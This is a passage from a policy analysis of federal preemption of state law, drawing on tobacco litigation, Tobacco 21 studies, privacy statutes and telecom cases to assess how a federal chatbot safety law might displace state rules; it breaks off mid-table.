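In 1964, a committee advising the Surgeon General concluded that smoking was hazardous enough to justify action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then issued a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to warn that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". New York and several other states also moved to regulate.

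Congress acted before the FTC enforced its rule. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required a milder warning, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", on packs only. It barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs or any health statement in advertisements. Congress wanted to inform the public and to protect the economy from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules.

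The advertising provisions were due to expire in July 1969. As that date approached, the FTC revived its proposal, the Federal Communications Commission considered banning broadcast commercials, and California's Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print as well as on air. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969. The Act strengthened the label to say that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette commercials on radio and television. It also barred the states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

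The new advertising clause bound only the states, so state legislatures could not extend the warning to print advertisements, but the FTC could, and did so in 1972.

### Which of Rose Cipollone's claims survived

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984, a year after she and her husband sued three cigarette manufacturers under New Jersey law. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 because one of the manufacturers, Liggett, had broken promises about safety in its advertising. It awarded her estate nothing because it found that she knowingly accepted the danger and was 80 percent responsible for her injuries. The jury could consider the companies' advertising only up to the end of 1965, because an appeals court had held that the federal warning label ruled out claims about later advertising.

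In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), seven justices held that the 1965 Act stopped legislatures and agencies from dictating particular warnings but did not block suits for damages. On the 1969 clause, three justices would have let every claim proceed and two would have let none, so the remaining four decided the outcome. Justice Stevens wrote for those four that the clause's phrase "requirement or prohibition" includes duties a jury enforces, since an award of damages can govern a company's conduct as effectively as a statute. Under his opinion, whether a claim survived depended on the legal duty behind it.

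| Claim about conduct after the 1969 Act | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings | Lost | State law would be adding a warning |
| Advertisements neutralised the federal warning | Lost | A ban on playing down the risk is the reverse of a duty to warn |
| Negligent testing or research | Survived | It does not concern advertising or promotion |
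| Broken promises in advertisements | Survived | The company imposed the duty on itself |
| Deliberate false statements | Survived | The duty not to deceive is not "based on smoking and health" |
| Hiding facts that state law required companies to disclose outside advertising, for example to an agency | Survived | It does not concern advertising or promotion |
| Conspiracy to defraud | Survived | It rests on the same duty not to deceive |

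The companies also conceded that the clause did not generally block suits over manufacturing defects or over a failure to use a demonstrably safer design.

The surviving claims were harder to prove than failure to warn, which can rest on carelessness. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood, and the jury had rejected the family's fraud and conspiracy claims for the earlier period. The 1969 clause therefore removed one of the easier ways to win compensation, even though most kinds of claim remained.

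### Advertising rules and the duty not to deceive

In November 1998, Massachusetts and more than 40 other states settled their claims against the major cigarette manufacturers in return for payments and permanent court-ordered limits on the companies' conduct. Massachusetts's attorney general wanted to "close holes" in the settlement, and two months later the state issued rules that banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground and required indoor advertisements in shops near schools to be at least five feet above the floor.

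Massachusetts argued that its rules governed the location of advertisements, not their content, and were meant to limit children's exposure to them. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the 1969 clause preempted the rules for cigarettes. They reasoned that the clause covered all state requirements on cigarette advertising and that the concern about children could not be separated from the concern about health. The state could still apply the same zoning rules to all advertisements and ban sales to minors.

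The clause did not cover cigars or smokeless tobacco, but the Court struck down the same advertising limits for those products under the First Amendment. The 1,000-foot rule would have nearly banned truthful advertising to adults in much of the state's main urban areas. The five-foot rule made little sense because some children are taller than five feet and shorter children can look up. The Court upheld the requirement that shops keep tobacco behind the counter.

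Congress reversed part of this result in 2009 by letting states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, though not its content. Massachusetts could now reissue its rules without violating the preemption clause, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

*Lorillard* did not settle whether a suit over misleading advertising could proceed. Smokers in Maine sued Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, for describing cigarettes as "light" and lower in tar and nicotine. A machine test recorded lower levels, but the smokers alleged that the companies knew people compensated by taking bigger puffs or covering the filter's air holes, and so inhaled as much as before.

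In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), five U.S. Supreme Court justices let a suit proceed under Maine's general ban on deceptive trade practices. The ban does not mention smoking or health, and a rule against falsehood does not vary confusingly from state to state. The Massachusetts attorney general had also relied on a general deceptive-practices statute, but had used it to write rules aimed at tobacco.

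If Congress copied the cigarette clause for chatbots, states suing OpenAI under consumer-protection statutes for allegedly misrepresenting its products as safe could cite *Altria*. An attorney general who used the same kind of statute to write detailed rules for chatbots would probably lose under *Lorillard*.

### What the states could still do

The 1969 clause left the states some of their strongest tools. The Senate committee behind the bill explained that the clause would not affect taxes, sales to minors or bans on smoking in public buildings. States taxed cigarettes and restricted vending machines, and by 2001 more than 3,000 municipalities had limited smoking in public places or workplaces.

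Congress divided these powers again in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the FDA authority over tobacco products. The Act, as set out in FDA's *Section 916 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, gives federal regulators control of product standards, premarket review, labelling and manufacturing. States and localities may set stricter rules on sale, use and advertising. The Act does not preempt their taxes or state product-liability law.

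Manufacturers have tested this division by suing over local limits on flavoured e-cigarettes, arguing that a ban on flavours is a product standard. At least three federal appeals courts disagreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026). A city that bans sales of a finished product is not telling the manufacturer how to make it, and the Act expressly preserves state and local rules on sales.

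In litigation against the e-cigarette company JUUL, a court dismissed claims that the company's labels should have disclosed more about addiction, because the FDA had specified the nicotine warning's exact words and placement. Claims that JUUL had designed its products to addict users and appeal to young people could proceed, partly because the FDA had not yet set design standards for e-cigarettes.

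### Needham raises the sales age to 21

Local power over tobacco sales allowed Needham, Massachusetts, to run a small experiment. The town raised its minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 19 in April 2003, to 20 a year later and to 21 in April 2005. It was the first American town to set the age at 21, and no other did so until 2012.

Researchers compared Needham's high school students with those in 16 surrounding communities that had not adopted a minimum tobacco sales age of 21. They used anonymous classroom surveys from 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2012, each with more than 16,000 students.

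| | Needham | 16 comparison communities |
|---|---|---|
| Smoked in the past 30 days, 2006 | 13% | 15% |
| Smoked in the past 30 days, 2010 | 7% | 12% |
| Under-18 smokers who bought cigarettes in shops, 2006 | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| Under-18 smokers who bought cigarettes in shops, 2012 | 11.6% | 19.0% |

Drinking fell at about the same rate in Needham as elsewhere, which suggests that Needham's students were not simply giving up risky habits in general. The drop in shop purchases is also consistent with the law making cigarettes harder to get.

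But the first survey took place more than a year after the tobacco sales age reached 21, so the study had no baseline from before the change. Older surveys show smoking in Needham falling from 20 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2005, while the statewide rate stayed at 21 percent. That drop coincided with the first increases in the sales age, but the 16 neighbouring communities might not have followed the statewide trend. Needham also banned tobacco sales in pharmacies in 2009. From 2010 to 2012, smoking fell faster in the other communities than in Needham.

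Enforcement may have mattered as much as the age limit. Inspectors made 57 test purchases in Needham in 2008 and found no illegal sales to anyone under 18, while the failure rate across Massachusetts towns with state-funded programmes was 8.3 percent. Michelle Minton's *The Push to Raise the Legal Age to Buy Tobacco to 21*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, rejects the claim that the age limit caused the decline. The data do not justify so firm a rejection. But although thousands of students answered the surveys, only one town had changed its law, so the data cannot rule out another local cause.

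About 30 localities, mostly in Massachusetts, had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 before 2015. That year the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, projected in a report that a national age of 21 would eventually reduce the number of 15- to 17-year-olds who start smoking by 25 percent. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access*, the institute's report sped up adoption. In 2016, Hawaii and California became the first states to set the age at 21. By December 2019, when Congress set the same age nationally, more than 500 localities and 19 states had passed such laws.

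Congress therefore had much more than Needham's results to draw on. *Beyond Tobacco Prevention* describes an analysis of data from 2009 to 2019 that found that people aged 18 to 20 smoked less under statewide laws. The evidence on younger teenagers is less certain. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding the evidence base* that two recent reviews found a possible but not statistically significant reduction in youth smoking.

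### How companies used state preemption against towns

Some states would not have allowed Needham's experiment. In 2014, 19 states barred localities from setting a stricter sales age than the state's, according to *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* (Dobbs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2023). Although these laws let states override towns, rather than Congress override states, they show why a regulated industry may prefer to deal with one higher level of government.

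Tobacco companies began seeking state preemption in 1985. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) explains that the industry had trouble influencing local officials but more success in state capitals. Its allies often introduced a preemption bill soon after a state's first local smoking ordinance. The industry publicly argued for a "level playing field" among businesses in different towns, but its internal documents show that it also feared smoke-free rules would reduce sales.

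By the end of 2001, 18 states preempted local smoking restrictions in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants. Mowery and colleagues counted an average of 35 local ordinances in those states and 81 elsewhere, but the numbers varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. They found that smokers in states with preemption were significantly less supportive of smoke-free rules. Preemption may have reduced support by depriving residents of local debates and the experience of living under such rules, but smokers' opposition could also have helped preemption laws pass.

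Comparing the same states over time gives stronger evidence. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025) followed 18 states from 1999 to 2021 and found that fewer localities passed smoke-free rules while preemption was in force. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption, and 27 did after its repeal.

In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal preemption of local smoking rules, and by the end of 2011 eight others had fully or partly repealed theirs. Corporate Accountability's *Big Tobacco set public health back decades by pitting states against cities* cites a study that found repeal took 11 years on average, and that states had repealed fewer than half of 25 such laws. Colorado repealed its tobacco preemption law in 2019, and voters then approved at least nine local tobacco taxes, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better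 Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022).

Seven states introduced or expanded preemption of local tobacco sales ages as they raised their own minimum age to 21, bringing the number of states with such preemption to 26 by October 2022. Altria supported bills that combined the higher age with broader preemption. Such a bill was a victory for child safety, and legislators could present it as one, but it also stopped towns from trying further measures. Chatbot companies could benefit in the same way from a federal child safety bill that set modest duties and barred states from imposing stricter ones.

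Local rules can also do harm. The Reason Foundation's *State tobacco and nicotine preemption and public health promotion* supports state preemption of local rules because some localities ban flavoured nicotine products that the FDA has authorised. A smoker who cannot buy a less harmful substitute may keep smoking. This is a good reason to override such bans, but a weak reason to stop towns from raising the sales age.

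### An AI notice as a defence

Suppose Congress required every chatbot to display "You are talking to an AI" and barred the states from imposing any other safety requirement on what operators tell users. The Raines' failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI would probably fail, as Cipollone's did, because a jury would have to find that OpenAI should have told users more. Their design claims would have a much better chance, since even the cigarette companies conceded that such claims generally survived preemption.

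The outcome is harder to predict if a family argues that the chatbot's behaviour cancelled out the notice. For example, a teenager might see the notice and then spend an hour with a chatbot that professes to love her. The *Cipollone* plurality rejected a similar claim about advertisements that played down the danger of smoking. But a chatbot's words, unlike cigarette advertisements, are the product itself, so a clause about what operators tell users could displace state rules on romantic role-play and crisis referrals as well as state warnings.

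The AI notice would also be a poorer warning than the cigarette label, which at least named a danger to health. The notice would tell a user that she is talking to software, but not that she might become dependent on it or that it might respond badly if she is suicidal. Yet if Congress barred additional warnings, courts could treat the notice as enough. In *Altria*, the Supreme Court interpreted the cigarette law as Congress's decision that the federal warnings were "both necessary and sufficient".

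A notice could help an operator even without preemption. The jury found Rose Cipollone mostly responsible for her own injuries, which shows how much a user's knowledge of a risk can matter. An operator could similarly argue that an adult who saw a notice every hour knew what he was using. That argument is weaker when the user is a child or the notice does not mention the risk that caused the injury.

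Chatbots can be made safer in ways that cigarettes cannot, since an operator can add crisis detection, limit sessions or reduce flattery. If a required notice replaced duties to take such steps, users would lose more protection than smokers did under the cigarette label. Taxes and broad sales bans, among the main tools that Congress left to the states for tobacco, would be a poor substitute for rules on how a chatbot behaves. A state would also have less reason to discourage chatbot use, because some chatbots may help people, as the Therabot trial suggests.

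E-cigarettes are a closer comparison, because the FDA weighs their benefit to adult smokers against their appeal to young people. In May 2026 it authorised two fruit-flavoured e-cigarette products, the first it had allowed, partly because they have a built-in lock. To unlock them, users must verify their age with government identification, keep a paired phone nearby and pass occasional biometric checks. A regulator could similarly approve a mental-health chatbot for adults on condition that its operator reliably kept children out.

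In 1986, Congress barred states from requiring their own health statements for smokeless tobacco but expressly preserved suits for damages. Similar wording for chatbots would give operators a uniform notice. It would displace Washington State's hourly reminder but leave the state's crisis protocol in force, and a jury in a damages suit could still decide whether the federal notice had been enough.

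## Data privacy: state laws with and without a federal rule

Federal cigarette law has one main preemption clause, but Congress has written several for personal data, and they differ in how they treat the states. Congress has also left two large subjects in data privacy without a general federal statute.

| Subject | Federal statute | State rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | HIPAA (1996) | Stricter privacy rules |
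| Data collected online from children under 13 | COPPA (1998) | Rules that are not "inconsistent" with it |
| Commercial email | CAN-SPAM Act (2003) | Bans on deception, and laws not specific to email |
| Data breaches | No general statute | Nearly all |
| Consumer data in general | No general statute | Nearly all |

### Medical records, children's data and spam

Federal rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limit how doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors use patients' records. These rules set a minimum, and states may protect medical privacy more strictly. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but some can sue under state law. In *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2014), a clinic answered a subpoena by sending a woman's records to a court without telling her, and her former partner read them. Connecticut's highest court held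 that HIPAA did not preempt her negligence suit and that HIPAA's rules could help show what a careful clinic would have done.

HIPAA's coverage depends on who holds the information. It normally protects a therapist's notes about a patient's depression but not what the patient tells a companion chatbot, because the chatbot's operator is not a health care provider. Some states have filled this gap. California extended its medical confidentiality law to mental-health apps in 2022. A year later, Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting health data they don't need for the service, and lets consumers sue.

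The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. States may not impose liability "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities" under the Act. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jones v. Google, LLC* (2023), children alleged that Google had secretly tracked them online. COPPA does not let families sue, so the children relied on state law. According to the FTC (2023), which filed a brief supporting the children, Google argued that COPPA preempted every state-law claim about children's online privacy.

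The court disagreed. It held that a state law is not inconsistent with COPPA if it supplements the Act or requires the same thing, and that the word "treatment" did not make public enforcement exclusive. *Jones* would therefore help Washington defend its private right of action if Congress passed a chatbot law that relied on public enforcement. But the children sued over conduct that they said also violated COPPA, so the case did not test a state rule that demanded more than COPPA.

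Congress left states much less room to regulate spam. In September 2003, California banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it in advance, and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. The ban was due to start on January 1, 2004, but two weeks earlier President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies email people until they opt out and gives recipients no right to sue. The Act supersedes any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except for rules against falsity or deception. California's ban never took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced spam.

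Congress could do the same to chatbot laws, most of which take effect in 2027. A clause modelled on CAN-SPAM would displace Washington's hourly reminder and its rules on romantic role-play. It might spare the state's rule against chatbots claiming to be human, because that rule targets deception. It would probably also preserve the Raines' suit against OpenAI, because CAN-SPAM expressly exempts state tort law that is not specific to email. That wording is clearer than the bare exception for "generally applicable" laws in many AI bills.

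### Breach notification spreads to every state

In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers, notified about 35,000 Californians. After a public outcry, it also notified about 110,000 people in other states, where no law required it to.

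Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) count 32 other states that passed breach laws within five years of California's taking effect in 2003, in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Another 13 followed in the next five years, and South Dakota and Alabama were the last, in 2018. All fifty states therefore adopted broadly similar rules without Congress, but residents of the last two waited fifteen years longer than Californians.

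Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the staggered dates to test whether the laws work. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, they used consumers' identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had passed a law with changes in states that had not. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

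The effect on identity theft as a whole is small. Breaches caused at most 35 percent of the thefts whose cause was known, so the laws would have prevented about 2 percent of all cases. But identity theft cost companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005, and 2 percent of that is more than $1 billion.

The estimate is also fragile. An earlier draft, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008), used fewer years of data and found no statistically significant effect, even after accounting for income, urbanisation and the strictness of each law. Complaints are an imperfect measure, because a person who receives a notice may check her accounts and report a theft she would otherwise have missed. Some companies also notify customers nationwide, as ChoicePoint eventually did, which makes states with and without these laws more alike. Both problems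 could hide a real benefit. But many states also passed laws during the same years letting residents freeze their credit, and those laws could explain part of the fall.

A newer study by Aniket Kesari, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, separates the laws by what they require. Kesari compared each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path until then. Basic duties to notify consumers and private rights of action had little effect. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced reported identity theft by about 10 percent. Laws with no exception for low-risk breaches seemed to increase it by about 4 percent, perhaps because people learned to ignore frequent warnings.

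Researchers could not have made that comparison if Congress had imposed one uniform law in 2005. The finding also suggests that the reports that chatbot operators must file with state offices in California and Colorado could matter more than the notices users see, if the reports contain useful information.

### Twenty-three privacy laws, mostly on one model

California passed the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in 2018. Such laws typically let people see, delete and move their personal data and stop companies from selling it. Vermont became the 23rd state with one in June 2026 (LaCasse, *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*). Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma passed theirs earlier that year. Counts differ because some trackers include Florida's law, which applies only to very large companies.

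Most states followed Virginia's 2021 law, which businesses prefer to California's. Crenshaw (2026), an executive at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calls it the "Consensus Privacy Approach" and complains that California and Maryland have imposed stricter and costlier rules. The Chamber had also sent letters about the Virginia, Texas and Tennessee bills (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the four newest laws as "largely Virginia-style".

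The state laws are worded similarly enough to suggest copying. *The State of Privacy* (Johnson, 2026), a later ITIF report, compares 21 of them and finds that 19 define personal data in essentially the same way. All 21 let people obtain, move and delete their data. The laws differ mainly on whether one signal can opt a person out everywhere, and whether companies always get a chance to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

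This evidence shows that business groups supported a model that spread widely, but not that they wrote each bill. The same caution applies to technology companies and the chatbot bills. Some states have improved on the model. Vermont's law resembles Connecticut's, which is stronger than Virginia's, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed an earlier Vermont bill in 2024, partly because it let residents sue some companies. In June 2026 the Massachusetts House voted 146–0 for a bill that would allow private suits in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). On its campaign page *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, the ACLU of Massachusetts accuses technology companies of lobbying to weaken the final text.

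### Why Congress has not passed a privacy law

Members of Congress have come close to a deal twice. In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53–2. Democrats had accepted preemption of most state privacy laws, and Republicans had accepted a limited private right of action. Both no votes came from California Democrats. California's privacy agency also opposed the bill, which would have replaced much of the state's privacy law and limited the state's power to pass stronger rules. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, never brought the bill to a floor vote. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell objected that its enforcement provisions were too weak, partly because they restricted private suits.

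Cantwell then negotiated the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. It offered a similar bargain, but this time Republicans, including Ted Cruz and House leaders, opposed the right to sue. Shortly before a committee vote, the sponsors removed civil rights provisions and lost the support of civil rights groups, and the committee cancelled the vote. A chatbot bill that combined preemption with a private right to sue would face the same opponents, the Californians who objected to preemption in 2022 and the Republicans who objected to private suits in 2024.

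House Republicans tried again in April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act, without a bipartisan deal. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) reports that the bill came from a working group that the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had set up a year earlier. It would displace any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", as quoted in Mondaq's *Here We Go Again*. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told members at a June hearing that small businesses were struggling with differing state rules.

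Fitzgerald (2026), testifying for the privacy organisation EPIC, said the bill would set a national ceiling weaker than the weakest state law. Mondaq's article, by contrast, calls the bill "pretty middle of the road" compared with state laws. Fitzgerald also told the committee that earlier negotiators had tried to write a bill stronger than any state's law. That may have been their aim, but California's regulators did not think the 2022 bill achieved it.

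Congress had enacted no comprehensive privacy law by autumn 2026, though Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills in September. Like the chatbot bills, the SECURE Data Act will lapse with this Congress unless both chambers pass it first. While Congress delays, nearly half of Americans still have no comprehensive privacy protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act* (2026), an opinion article supporting the bill.

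### The trillion-dollar patchwork

Supporters of preemption often cite ITIF's estimate that fifty state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The figure covers only out-of-state costs, which businesses in one state bear because of other states' laws. Castro and colleagues estimate these costs at $98 billion to $112 billion a year. TechNet, a technology trade group, helped pay for the report, though ITIF says it kept editorial independence.

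Castro and colleagues scored how restrictive each state was from 2003 to 2021. They gave a state one point for each restriction it had passed, such as a right to delete data. They then added the restrictions passed by every other state, each weighted by the share of national retail, finance and advertising in the state that passed it, so California's laws counted for much more than South Dakota's. Finally, they multiplied each score by how much an industry relies on data, measured by its software spending per worker.

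They compared the index with industry profits in each state. Each extra point was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in profits. To estimate the cost of California's law, they multiplied 0.39 percent by its ten restrictions and by the state's $1.19 trillion in private-sector profits, which gave $46 billion a year. This step treats one restriction as one point on the index, even though the index also depends on how much data an industry uses.

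For the fifty-state forecast, Castro and colleagues assumed that states would pass privacy laws as quickly as they had passed breach laws. They assigned ten restrictions to strict states, four to moderate states and two to lenient states.

The model's biggest weakness is that it does not measure how much the laws differ. If every state passed an identical law with four restrictions, a company in a small state would score almost eight, with four points from its own state's law and nearly four from the copies elsewhere. The model would count one set of rules almost twice. In practice, a company that has built a tool to delete Californians' data can use it for Virginians at little extra cost. Identical laws still add some cost because separate regulators may interpret the same words differently, but nothing in the model supports doubling the cost. Johnson's finding that state laws agree more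 than they disagree makes the assumption that each law adds a separate burden look even weaker.

The statistics are also weak. The model accounts for the year, the industry and the size of a state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states, which Cohen and Einav did control for in their seat-belt study. Nearly all the laws on ITIF's list from before 2018 only required breach notices, so the data include few examples of the broader rights whose cost the model estimates. Even if the model were sound, its published margin of error would put the ten-year figure between about $0.4 trillion and $1.7 trillion.

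Many of the costs would also remain under a federal law. Castro and colleagues checked their model by adding up individual costs for 2021, which came to $79.9 billion. About $55 billion of that was value businesses lost from having less data and less effective advertising. A national law with the same restrictions would cause the same losses and save only the cost of duplication. Congress could reduce the other costs only by protecting privacy less.

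ITIF's press release *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) presents the trillion dollars as the extra cost compared with a single federal law, but ITIF did not estimate the cost of a federal law in its 2022 model. An earlier ITIF report (2019), which used a different method, estimated that a strict federal law would cost about $122 billion a year.

ITIF also assigned $20 billion to $23 billion a year in out-of-state costs to businesses with fewer than 50 workers, based on their share of payroll. Many of those businesses are exempt. Texas, Nebraska and Minnesota exclude small businesses from their privacy laws, and Alabama excludes companies that have fewer than 500 employees and do not sell personal data.

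The estimate leaves out all benefits, such as fewer identity thefts. The University of Vermont's *Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) cites an IBM study in which data breaches cost $1.04 million more at organisations with serious compliance failures than at those with few. Companies that neglect compliance may also be careless in other ways that make breaches worse, so better compliance might not save that much. Still, a full accounting would include some benefit.

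California's official assessment of its 2018 law gives a more concrete figure of $55 billion. The state's consultants reached this total by estimating what firms of different sizes would spend, from about $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for one with more than 500. Castro and colleagues cite the total as an annual cost that supports their own estimate of $46 billion a year, but it cannot confirm that estimate because the assessment describes it as the one-off cost of initial compliance.

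The consultants relied partly on companies' own forecasts, so their figure is rough too. It also measures the cost of a first privacy law, while the case for preemption depends on what a company spends when the tenth or twentieth state passes a similar one. Neither ITIF nor California measured that. Companies' compliance budgets from before and after each new law would be much better evidence than either report.

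An estimate of the cost of twelve chatbot laws should likewise separate the duties an operator can meet with the same work in several states from those that need extra work, such as Colorado's age estimates.

### What chatbot operators already have to do

State privacy laws already cover many chatbot operators. They usually define sensitive data to include information that reveals a person's health conditions, sex life, sexual orientation or religious beliefs, all of which people discuss with companion chatbots. Of the 21 laws Johnson compares, all but those of California, Iowa and Utah require consent before a company collects or shares such data.

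It can be hard to tell which messages count as sensitive data. "My doctor says I have bipolar disorder" clearly reveals a health condition, but "I can't face tomorrow" may not. An operator that searches conversations for suicidal language, as the crisis protocols require, may create new sensitive data about the user. Legislators could let operators use that data to prevent harm but forbid its use in advertising.

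New privacy rules increasingly deal with AI directly. *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High Risk Activities* (Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz, 2026) reports that this year's laws put more emphasis on risk assessments and on disclosing the use of large language models. Operators that sell nationwide therefore already track which state each user is in, record users' consent and assess risks. They can adapt those systems for chatbot laws, which makes it harder to argue that state-by-state compliance is unworkable.

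Lawsuits could become a bigger expense than compliance. Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data, such as face scans, lets people sue without proving actual harm. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case, and Castro and colleagues report that Google withheld an art app from Illinois over concerns about the law. Oregon's chatbot law, which sets a $1,000 minimum award, could produce similar class actions. They are less likely in California because SB 1119 requires actual harm.

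A federal privacy law could also displace chatbot rules that its sponsors never mention. Utah bars companies from selling what people tell a mental-health chatbot, and California's SB 1119 restricts what a chatbot remembers about a child. Both rules concern personal data, so a company could argue that each one "relates to" the SECURE Data Act. Members of Congress who want to keep state chatbot laws would need exceptions in both the privacy bill and the AI bill.

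## Telephone and internet law: preemption without replacement rules

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cited telephone law in the letter that presented car safety as a precedent. It argued that the internet is "inherently interstate" and therefore needs one national standard. This argument is strongest for physical networks. Local and long-distance calls use the same wires and switches, so one state's rule about equipment can change service in other states.

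The Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025) describes the Communications Act of 1934 as a dual system, in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates interstate service and the states regulate service within their borders. Courts have let the FCC override state rules on local service when the local and interstate parts cannot be separated. In 1994, for example, the Ninth Circuit upheld a limited federal bar on state orders requiring regional telephone companies to sell information services through a separate business. The FCC had allowed the companies to sell those services through the same business that ran their lines, and a state order to split the two could have undone that permission for interstate service too.

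In 2007, the Eighth Circuit accepted a similar argument about internet phone calls. The FCC had found that working out where each call began and ended would cost far more than it was worth, and the court did not require companies to build a system to track this just so a state could regulate part of the traffic.

Chatbot operators are in a different position, since many already track which state a user is in and can vary their notices accordingly.

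### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

In the early 1990s, several states began opening their local telephone monopolies to competition. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Latest FCC Preemption Orders Part of Campaign to Support National Broadband Infrastructure* (2019) says these states prompted the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made competition national policy. Under the Act's provision on *Removal of barriers to entry* in the U.S. Code, no state or local rule may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from offering telecommunications service. The FCC must preempt a rule that does so, but only as far as necessary. It preempted dozens of state and local laws after 1996.

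States may still protect consumers, public safety and the quality of service, as long as their rules do not favour one competitor over another. The Chamber's letter cites the ban on state barriers but not this exception.

Cities in Tennessee and North Carolina wanted to extend their broadband networks to nearby areas with poor service, but state laws stood in the way. In 2015 the FCC tried to preempt those laws. The Sixth Circuit reversed the FCC's order in *State of Tenn. v. Fed. Commc'n Comm'n* (2016, via Justia) because Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to come between a state and its cities.

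A chatbot statute modelled on the 1996 Act would leave Washington's hourly notice requirement in force, because it doesn't keep any operator out of the market. Connecticut's limits on offering chatbots to minors would be more likely to be preempted, and Illinois's ban on AI therapy would be the most likely. Illinois could argue that the ban protects public welfare, but a company could reply that reserving therapy for licensed humans is not neutral between competitors.

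### Net neutrality and the 2018 repeal

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging them for priority. The FCC's power to impose such rules depends on how the law classifies broadband. The agency has broad power over a "telecommunications service", such as a telephone line, but very little over an "information service".

The FCC first tried to regulate net neutrality while classifying broadband as an information service, and courts struck down its efforts in 2010 and 2014. In 2015 it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted rules that survived in court. In 2018, under a new administration, it changed the classification back and repealed the rules, keeping only a requirement that providers disclose their practices. It also barred the states from imposing any rule it had repealed or any stricter rule on the subjects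 its order covered.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules but struck down its bar on state rules. An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so it cannot preempt state law on a subject it cannot regulate. The FCC had given up its power over net neutrality when it reclassified broadband. The agency pointed to a 1996 provision declaring a national policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but the court rejected the argument because a statement of policy does not delegate power.

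The court left open whether a particular state law might conflict with the repeal, since judges would first need the facts about that law. Judge Williams dissented, complaining that the majority let the FCC free the internet from heavy regulation but not "give its decision any effect in the real world" (quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy). He expected the strictest state's rules to prevail.

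California had already passed a law in 2018 that restored the repealed federal rules for customers in the state. Internet providers argued that it conflicted with the FCC's decision to leave broadband alone. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law. Judge Schroeder's opinion relied on the difference between two Supreme Court cases:

| Case | Did the agency have power to regulate? | Could the state regulate? |
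|---|---|---|
| *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978) | Yes: the Secretary of Transportation could have banned large oil tankers from Puget Sound and chose not to | No |
| *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) | No: Congress had denied the FCC power over local telephone rates | Yes |

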